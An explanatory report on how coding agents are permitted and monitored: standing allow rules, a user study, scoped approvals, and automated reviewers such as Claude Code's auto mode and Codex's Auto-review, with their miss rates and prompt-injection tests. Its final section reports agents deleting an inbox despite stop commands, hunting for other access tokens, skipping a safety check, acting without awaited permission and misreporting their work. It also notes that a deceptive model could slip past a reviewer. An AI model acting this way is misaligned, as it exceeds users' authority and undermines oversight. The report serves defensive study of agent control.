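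Users can review Claude Code's saved rules with the `/permissions` command, and changes take effect with Claude's next tool call. Other permissions are harder to withdraw, such as the folder access that persisted in old Cowork sessions.

### Permission to run Python

Suppose an analyst asks Claude Code to fix an error in a monthly report. Claude keeps running one test script with `python tests/test_totals.py`, and the analyst, tired of approving each run, adds an allow rule for `python *`.

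Python is an interpreter, so it runs whatever program it is given. The analyst was thinking of one script, but the rule covers any Python program, including one Claude has just written. Such a program could delete the archive folder, read the secrets file or send data to another computer. The analyst's deny rules may not prevent this, because they don't apply to what a script does once it is running.

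| Allow rule | What can run without a prompt |
|---|---|
| `python tests/test_totals.py` | That command, whatever the script contains at the time |
| `python *` | Any Python program |
| `*` | Any shell command |

Even the narrowest rule leaves a gap because it approves a script by name, and Claude can edit the script's contents. In Manual mode the analyst would normally get a prompt for the edit, but in acceptEdits mode Claude could edit the script and then run it without a prompt for either step.

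Rules as broad as `python *` appear to be common. Anthropic reported that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules that are "essentially equivalent in practice". If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that allowed almost anything. They could also be shares of the users who had written rules, in which case about a quarter of all active users had such a broad rule. Either way, the problem was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

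The 62% figure for people who had used bypass mode or "don't ask again" for a shell command is harder to interpret because Anthropic combines the two. A lasting approval for `npm test` permits far less than bypass mode does. None of these figures measures how often a broad rule led to damage.

Auto mode suspends a rule as broad as `python *`, but Claude Code restores it when the user leaves auto mode. If the analyst switches to Manual mode to supervise a delicate task more closely, Python programs will run without a prompt or a reviewer.

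### Yan's experiment

Programmers who write broad rules at least have a rough idea of what a command is. Yan tested standing rules on people outside the software industry, using everyday consequences instead of commands. In August 2026, 113 online participants in the United States each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and tidying up.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were out of scope: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading the user's bank transactions and private messages.

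Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, allowing eight and sending ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven out-of-scope actions, so participants still made every decision that counted towards the blocking rate. In the third, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

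| | Approve every action | Automated sorting | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an out-of-scope action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

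Standing rules cut the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan found that participants with standing rules blocked out-of-scope actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than those with automated sorting (3.2 to 25.8). These differences amount to about 1.4 and 1.0 more unwanted actions per person, respectively. Participants completed most of the required actions in all three arrangements. The time saved compared with approving each action was small enough to be due to chance, though a longer period of use would spread out the time spent setting the rules.

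The main reason for the weak protection is that participants mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The seven out-of-scope actions, multiplied by 35 people, then played out like this:

| Rule that applied | Out-of-scope actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
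| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran, a person had approved 133 at a prompt. Broad "allow" rules, the problem in Claude Code, allowed the other 15.

It isn't clear why these participants approved so much more than the others when asked. Selection could explain part of the gap, because someone who chose "never" for spending didn't get a prompt about the lounge pass. But it doesn't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps users feel safer approving a prompt when it comes from a rule they have just written, but there is no way to test this with Yan's data.

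Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as out of scope if the assigned task didn't require it, but a participant might have wanted travel insurance anyway. Among participants using their own rules, all 31 who were prompted about calling the airport approved it, as did most people in the other groups. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still about 61% with standing rules and 32% for people asked to approve every action. Participants had said beforehand what they would let an assistant do. When an "ask" rule later prompted them about a kind of out-of-scope action they had said should never happen, they approved it 24 times out of 56.

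The experiment has a single author, and its participants had no real money or messages at stake. Assignment was not entirely random, because Yan later recruited 19 of the standing-rules group's 35 members specifically for that group. The result is similar with only the randomly assigned participants, with a gap of 25.0 points from the group that approved everything. That gap also remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automated sorting did not, so it deserves less weight. The four categories were also very broad, so people may have chosen "ask" because neither alternative suited every case.

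However, broad categories can't explain every choice. Both private-information actions in the study were out of scope, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the assigned tasks. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't know in advance what would come up, so keeping the choice open probably seemed prudent.

### Connecting a plain rule to a tool

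A rule such as "never spend money" works only if the host can tell which tools spend money, and MCP's four risk hints don't include spending. Yan built a system between the agent and an MCP server that uses a model to label each tool from its name, description and inputs. The labels record the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects reach other people, money or the physical world. If several rules match, the system applies the strictest. If the model's confidence is low, the system prompts the user.

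Yan tested the labels on 100 tools that the system hadn't seen before. The model matched human annotators on the main type of action for 90% of the tools, and on the full set of action types for 69%. In a test of 120 tools, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules had a miss rate of 14% and a false-block rate of 4%, counted by tool. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the miss rate to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

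Those figures apply only to tools whose authors describe them honestly, since Yan didn't test misleading descriptions. The model also gave five of ten deliberately difficult tools different action labels on different runs. Yan concluded that the system isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The experiment with participants didn't use the system, so labelling errors didn't cause the weak protection there.

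### Approving a smaller area

ConLeash, a research system from May 2026, lets users give lasting permission without opening up a whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to search a sales folder for prices. An ordinary "Always Allow" button would let the agent use that search tool in every folder. ConLeash instead offers choices such as only this file or anything in the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

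ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties: where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (read, write, delete or run something). A new call *c* runs under an earlier approval *a* only if it stays within that approval on all four:

source(*c*) ⊆ source(*a*), destination(*c*) ⊆ destination(*a*), sensitivity(*c*) ⊆ sensitivity(*a*) and effects(*c*) ⊆ effects(*a*).

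Permission to read files in the sales folder therefore doesn't cover deleting them, which is a new effect, or emailing them, which changes the destination. If the closest matching rules conflict, ConLeash prompts the user.

People can also state absolute limits in ordinary language, such as never sending third parties files from outside the project. ConLeash turns these limits into deny rules that later approvals can't override. It also tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so it still treats a private file as unsafe to send after the file is compressed.

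A language model works out the four properties, and ordinary code then applies the rules. On 50 recorded work sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval, while an "Always Allow" for the whole tool detected none. The comparison favours ConLeash, because Li and colleagues used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted.

A user study also compared ConLeash with ordinary tool-level prompts. Its 16 participants, most of whom used AI agents at least weekly, tried both on a set of prepared tasks. Lasting approvals made up 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with tool-level prompts, where such an approval covered the whole tool. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls based on earlier approvals, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it.

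This suggests that people will settle more decisions in advance if the rule is narrow and they have a real request in front of them. Yan's participants had neither a narrow rule nor a real request. But the ConLeash group was small, and an author moderated every session. The main results also don't include how often participants refused when the agent went beyond an approval. Yan found that people often say yes at that point, so a well-placed prompt may still not stop the action. ConLeash also has no way to make an approval expire, for example at the end of the day.

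### When a rule is worth having

Standing rules reduce interruptions: Yan's participants got 39% fewer prompts even though they mostly chose "ask". Rules are also more predictable than a tired person. "Never" rules blocked every out-of-scope action they covered, while participants refused only a third of those that reached them through "ask". But the "never" rules also blocked 11 required actions.

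Users need some say in these rules because no vendor can write one set that suits everybody. Michael and Roesner give the example of a company that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency, yet still be too permissive for someone who never wants to share their passport.

Two groups of users had the chance to set useful limits in advance and mostly didn't, which is evidence against relying on users' rules. Many Claude Code users decide far too much in advance, often with a rule they wrote to get past a single command. Yan's participants decided too little in advance and then approved the actions they were prompted about.

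Rules seem to work best where the right answer rarely depends on the task. OpenAI lets the agents its staff use run commands that view code changes or inspect servers, and many people could safely forbid an agent to read their private messages. Deletion is harder to set a rule for, because the same user may want duplicates deleted but the only copy of a client's data kept. A rule for a particular folder, such as an archive, would handle that better than a rule for all deletions, but the user has to think of the folder beforehand.

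Software could help by proposing rules based on the user's past approvals. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could offer to allow all messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. The user would still have to check that the proposed rule isn't too broad, but could do so once instead of for every message. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

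## Can a second model answer in the user's place?

A standing rule requires people to predict what an agent will do. An automated reviewer, like an approval prompt, comes into play only after the agent proposes an action, but a second model, not the user, decides whether to allow it. Anthropic described Claude Code's reviewer, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex the following month. Both block most commands that look dangerous. They do much worse with ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, usually because the user never said which targets were off limits.

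### Auto mode, step by step

Suppose a user in auto mode asks Claude Code to "clean up the old files", and Claude decides to delete the archive folder. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation and its March account of the design describe these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the standing rules. In this example none of them covers the command.
2. Read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder run without review. Claude can therefore list the folder's contents freely, but the delete command is a shell command and goes to the reviewer.
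3. The reviewer makes a fast first check, with a bare yes or no and no reasoning. Anthropic instructs it to err towards blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the command runs.
4. If the first check flags the command, the reviewer looks at the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. This second answer is final.
5. If the answer is still to block, Claude Code refuses the command and gives Claude a reason, which is usually just the name of the rule that applied. Claude then has to find a safer way to do the task, without trying to get around the block.

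Most actions pass the first check, so Claude Code spends time reasoning only when there is some doubt. The archive deletion should fail both checks, because "clean up the old files" doesn't name the folder. Claude might then move the files elsewhere or ask the user about them.

After Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses auto mode and starts prompting the user again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these limits, which Anthropic intended as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. In March, if an automated run reached a limit and had no user to prompt, Claude Code ended the run. By November, Claude Code instead refused the action and let Claude keep working.

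Claude can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate agent that reports back to it. The subagent receives Claude's instructions as though they came from the user, so everything it does would look authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its work as a whole. If the last check finds a problem, Claude still gets the report, with a warning attached.

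### Why the reviewer doesn't see Claude's explanations

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of Claude's tool calls. Claude Code's requests to the reviewer leave out Claude's messages to the user and the tool results.

Anthropic hides Claude's messages from the reviewer so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, for example if Claude writes that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. It also hides tool results because prompt injections arrive in them. A separate scan checks those results for injections and warns Claude about suspicious ones. To succeed, an attacker would have to get past the scan and mislead Claude into proposing an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that hasn't seen the attacker's text.

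In Anthropic's tests of other arrangements, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it also received Claude's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The reviewer lacks facts it sometimes needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't determine whether Claude looked up that ID or guessed it. Anthropic accepted this drawback in exchange for protection against injections. It has since restored some of the reviewer's information. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now checks for such work and passes the result to the reviewer.

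### How Codex's reviewer differs

Auto-review, which answers Codex's requests to leave the sandbox, differs from auto mode in several ways. The details about Codex come from the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code's auto mode (November 2026) | Codex's Auto-review (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network requests and outside tools that no rule settles | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
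| What it sees | User's messages, project instructions, most tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
| What it doesn't see | Claude's messages and tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Looking things up | Gets a few facts from Claude Code, such as uncommitted work | Can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

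Codex's reviewer can read tool results, so it could find out who owns job abc123. But those results could contain an attacker's text, and the agent's visible updates could contain persuasive excuses. OpenAI relies more on the sandbox, which limits the damage from actions that don't need approval, but harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, which OpenAI published a week after the release, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that a separate agent should decide on approval requests, because the agent doing the work has a reason to treat them as one more obstacle. They illustrate the effect of a separate reviewer with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer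 way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have had to ask the user about all 720.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. OpenAI treats this as a measure of usability, which assumes the staff were right. If some of them were approving by reflex, a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

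Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included injections that deleted or altered data, the denial rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

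OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have denied, a risk Wang and colleagues had warned about. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

A reviewer model also can't help unless it is turned on. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. He found that this happened most often in full access mode, with no sandbox and no Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

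### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can let through an action it should have blocked or block one it should have allowed. The miss rate and the false-block rate measure these errors separately:

miss rate = bad actions allowed ÷ all bad actions

false-block rate = legitimate actions blocked ÷ all legitimate actions

Neither figure means much without the other, since a reviewer could avoid every miss by blocking everything.

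In March 2026, Anthropic reported both rates for each stage of auto mode. It measured them on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, 52 real overeager actions that staff had refused or someone had later flagged, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
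| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first check caught. These errors account for more than half of the misses in both sets of dangerous actions. Reasoning can help the reviewer recognize that an alarming command is harmless, but it can also lead the reviewer to excuse a dangerous one.

When the reviewing model wrongly approves an action, it has usually mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, it may treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The request doesn't authorise that. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

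The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic called it "the honest number" because Claude had really made these mistakes, while the data leaks were written for the test. Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

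Even a low false-block rate can produce many false blocks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's March rates, the reviewer would correctly block about eight dangerous actions and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. A user who noticed that most blocks were mistakes might start approving retries without reading them. Fatigue could then return, though the user would have far fewer decisions to make.

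### What changed by August

Auto mode became stricter about data over the following months. In August Anthropic described "hard" rules for actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The reviewer also began to consider whether a code repository is public or private before anything goes into it, because a file that is routine to add to a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

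Some of these changes came out of Anthropic's two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic published the result without a matching false-block rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions of every kind.

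Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
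| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The reviewer contributed little to Claude's result, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. In Codex, Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. The test didn't include either company's own browser extension, so the figures don't reflect any protections built into those. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

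None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times, which is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would still be compatible with about 4% of all scenarios working. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could adapt to the current one might do better.

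Willison (2026) doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack disguised as ordinary setup instructions in someone else's software. An agent that follows such instructions is doing what a developer would normally want. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

### Ordinary commands, wrong targets

The tests so far mostly used actions with a visible sign of danger, such as data going to a stranger. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that would have been fine on a different target. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. Under the answer key, only the user's own files may be deleted, but the request doesn't mention that. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer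 approves.

The tests, published in November, covered the coding agents Claude Code 2.1.311, Codex 0.164.0 and Alibaba's Qwen Code 0.26.1. Each agent did 128 ordinary tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting files or branches, and faced 244 cases with prompt injections. All the out-of-scope actions occurred in the ordinary tasks.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
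|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. In these tasks, a block gave almost no indication of whether the user would have objected.

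The table isn't a fair ranking of the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. The Claude Code figure is also unstable and rests on only 24 actions. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted them, the reviewer missed 10 one time and 16 another. Codex's settings sent its reviewer more commands than usual, including some inside the sandbox that the recommended settings would have run without review.

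To find the cause, Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions, changing one thing at a time. They first tried a stronger reviewing model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the detailed second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions from the prompt-injection cases, up from 23.

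More information about the targets didn't help much either. In this comparison, nine models judging the actions under a common procedure missed 58% with the usual information, 62% when they could also read tool results, and 59% when they were also told each target's current details, such as its owner. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a reviewer that has no reason to think colleagues' files are off limits.

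Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request in a single statement. For the file clean-up, the statement limited deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to a particular user and a particular part of the software, but didn't list them. The reviewers then judged the same actions again.

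| Product | Miss rate without the rule | Miss rate with the rule | False-block rate without the rule | False-block rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although a reviewer normally reduces one by accepting more of the other. The drop in Codex's false blocks was small and could be due to chance. The statement gave the reviewers a way to tell good actions from bad ones, which a stronger model or a stricter instruction couldn't do.

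### Why some misses remained

Reviewers still need to know what a command refers to. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the job's owner appears only in the result of an earlier search. Under the common procedure, models that knew the rule missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't read tool results and 4% when they could.

Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see those results, so Anthropic's defence against injections makes it harder to enforce a limit the user has stated clearly. As a compromise, the harness could look up a few facts, such as the owner, and pass only those to the reviewer, as Claude Code already does with uncommitted work. In late 2026 a developer could also do this with a hook that attaches a note to a tool's result for the reviewer to read.

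Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. With the rule stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small.

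The reviewer identified the action as one the user hadn't authorised and approved it anyway. According to OpenAI's account of its internal settings, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones with enough authorisation from the user. The account doesn't cover medium-risk actions that the user has ruled out. A user who has written "only my files" would presumably want a colleague's files left alone even if they could be restored.

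### Danger and scope

In Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's reviewer blocked only 46% of out-of-scope actions. Both figures can be right because the actions were bad for different reasons.

| What was wrong with the action | Claude Code's miss rate | Codex's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The command was plainly dangerous (Anthropic, August) | 11% | Not tested |
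| The agent was overeager (Anthropic, March; OpenAI, April) | 17% | 9.7% |
| It broke a rule the user hadn't stated (Yang and colleagues, November) | 54% | 93% |
| It broke a rule the user had stated (Yang and colleagues, November) | 8% | 20–26% |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the rows come from different actions and product versions, and OpenAI's overeager actions were artificial while Anthropic's were real. The jump in the third row is too large to explain that way.

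A reviewer can recognise a command that wipes a disk without knowing anything about the task, and such a command is almost always wrong. But deleting a colleague's old test results looks exactly like deleting the user's own, and whether it is acceptable depends on an understanding between people that often nobody has written down. So even a reviewer that is very good at spotting danger can have no way to judge whether an action is within scope.

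Product figures that measure only danger can therefore give users too much confidence. A team that reads "89%" might reasonably expect auto mode to stop an agent from restarting another team's service. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate also say how they decided which actions were out of scope and whether the request had mentioned the limits.

### Is the test unfair?

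One objection is that a reviewer can't enforce a limit nobody has stated. A new employee given the same request might delete the same files, and blaming the employee would seem harsh.

The objection is correct that most of the 54% to 93% reflects missing information, so those figures don't measure the reviewers' general ability. The limits in the benchmark are also deliberately unclear, so ordinary requests may produce fewer such errors.

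But the objection doesn't make the reviewer an adequate replacement for the user. In the file clean-up, a user who saw a colleague's name in an approval prompt would know at once that something was wrong, even though they had never mentioned colleagues. Users often approve without reading, but handing the decision to a model removes the only party that knew the unwritten rule.

A reviewer can also detect when it lacks the information to tell whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic's instructions treat everything Claude chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and the actions blocked by default include deleting things that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name. On a strict reading, the reviewer should have blocked many of the actions it missed, but the same reading would have made it block many authorised ones, because the user hadn't named those targets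 either.

When an agent is really unsure, it is better for it to ask the user a question, such as "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?" Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear, though they didn't measure how often agents would have to. But Anthropic said in November 2026 that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request or written instructions call for them.

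The remaining misses are also evidence against the objection. Even once the limits were explicit, the three products approved 8% to 26% of the actions that broke them.

### What the user still has to supply

Users can help most by saying which environment, whose files and which part of the project the task covers. "Clean up the old files, but only ones I created, and leave the archive alone" would be enough for the earlier example. Naming the exact target is even better. When the request named it, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did in 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of experiments and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed out-of-scope actions in 31% of requests, and Codex did in 75%.

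A sentence stating the limits helps even before the reviewer has an action to judge. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated, and in 384 runs no agent proposed an action that the answer key marked as out of scope. In the original runs, out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 tasks for Claude Code, 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. The share of tasks that ended exactly as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

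Real users would probably do less well. Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. They didn't test partial or mistaken statements. People leave out rules that seem too obvious to mention. A user who has always worked alone in a folder may not think to say "only my files" when a colleague starts using it.

Limits that apply to every task are easier to supply, because someone can write them down once. In Claude Code, a line about shared files can go in CLAUDE.md, a project file that both Claude and the reviewer read. For a limit that must hold every time, a deny rule or an account without access to other people's files is still safer. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

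### What users can see, change and switch off

Users can read the rules for both reviewers. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's policy with Codex's source code. Claude Code prints its rules in plain English when the user runs `claude auto-mode defaults`, and a similar command shows the rules with the user's changes included.

Finding out why a reviewer made a decision is harder. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions and lets users allow Claude to retry one, but the reason given is often just a label such as "Data Exfiltration". The list also leaves out actions the reviewer should have blocked but approved. OpenAI gives Codex a written explanation for each denial and saves the reviewer's sessions on the user's computer by default, so users can check the approvals too.

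Users can overrule some of the second model's decisions. In Codex, they can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer looks at it again and can still refuse. In Claude Code, they can approve an action in the chat if they are specific enough, unless a hard rule blocks it. To run an action blocked by a hard rule, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Both companies let users and administrators edit the policy. In Claude Code, the most useful change is usually to list their organization's own repositories, websites and storage, because the reviewer otherwise treats them as external and blocks routine work. Anthropic's October 2026 instructions describe a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, even those covered by a narrow allow rule. This closes the gap that let `git reset --hard` through in the earlier example, but adds a short wait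 to each command.

Users can accidentally weaken protection when they edit the rules. If a user writes their own list of hard rules and leaves out the entry `"$defaults"`, Claude Code discards the built-in rule against leaking data. A developer's exception can also override one of the company's softer rules, so administrators who need a firm limit have to use a hard rule or a deny rule. Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in a project's own folder, which prevents strangers from adding exceptions through the code they share.

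Users can switch either reviewer off. In a Claude Code terminal, they can change the mode for the current session with Shift+Tab or permanently with a setting. An administrator can disable auto mode for the whole company. In May 2026, OpenAI offered a Codex setting for choosing who answers approval requests. People who want to decide only a few things themselves can keep Claude Code's reviewer on and add ask rules for those things.

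## What is left to the acting model's own judgement?

"Ask" rules and automated reviewers apply only after the model has proposed an action. How the model interprets its instructions largely determines what it proposes and what it does after a refusal. Anthropic notes that instructions only influence what Claude tries to do, whereas Claude Code enforces permission rules. The model can therefore follow an instruction for weeks and then fail to follow it, even though nobody has changed a setting.

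### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show Yue telling it "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was using. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she then ended all the processes on that machine.

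The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to fit the model's text limit. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. The test conversation was too short to reveal this problem. Her account doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages.

A rule stored outside the conversation would have survived the compaction. Yue wanted only suggestions, so a rule denying deletion would not have hindered her until she was ready to act on them. Giving the agent read-only access to the account would have been safer still. Yan similarly concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

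Stopping an agent can also depend on either the model or the harness. Yue's messages worked only if the model obeyed them. In Claude Code, the harness ends the model's turn when a user answers "No" to a prompt in the main conversation without adding a comment.

### Four decisions no tier makes

The model chooses which action to propose. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. In another, after a software release failed a safety check, the agent retried it with an option that skips the check. Both agents could have reported the problem instead. An approval prompt lets the user refuse a bad proposal but doesn't show them what the agent could have proposed instead.

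Some of these proposals may not trigger a prompt. Claude Code treats `grep`, a command that searches text, as read-only, so an agent can often use it to look for passwords without asking. An administrator can narrow the model's choices by denying a whole tool, which Claude Code then hides from the model. The model still has to choose sensibly among the remaining tools.

**When to ask a question.** A harness can require approval for every deletion, but it can't easily detect that "old files" is ambiguous. The model has to notice this, ask, and wait for an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released in September, includes simulations by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model didn't always wait. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those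 cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated.

The acting model decides how to describe its actions. In Anthropic's example of an approval prompt, the description "Run the test suite" appears above the command `npm test`. Anthropic's automated reviewer doesn't see these descriptions, but the user does, and a user who can't read shell commands may have little else to judge the action by.

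The user also relies on the model's account of what it has done. OpenAI tested the accuracy of such accounts with coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims of checks the model hadn't done. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

The model decides what to do after a refusal. In late 2026, Claude Code users could attach a comment when they refused an action, and Claude received it as the reason for the refusal and continued working. A user could use the comment to rule out a whole approach, but it was only an instruction, so it didn't block a later command that an existing rule allowed.

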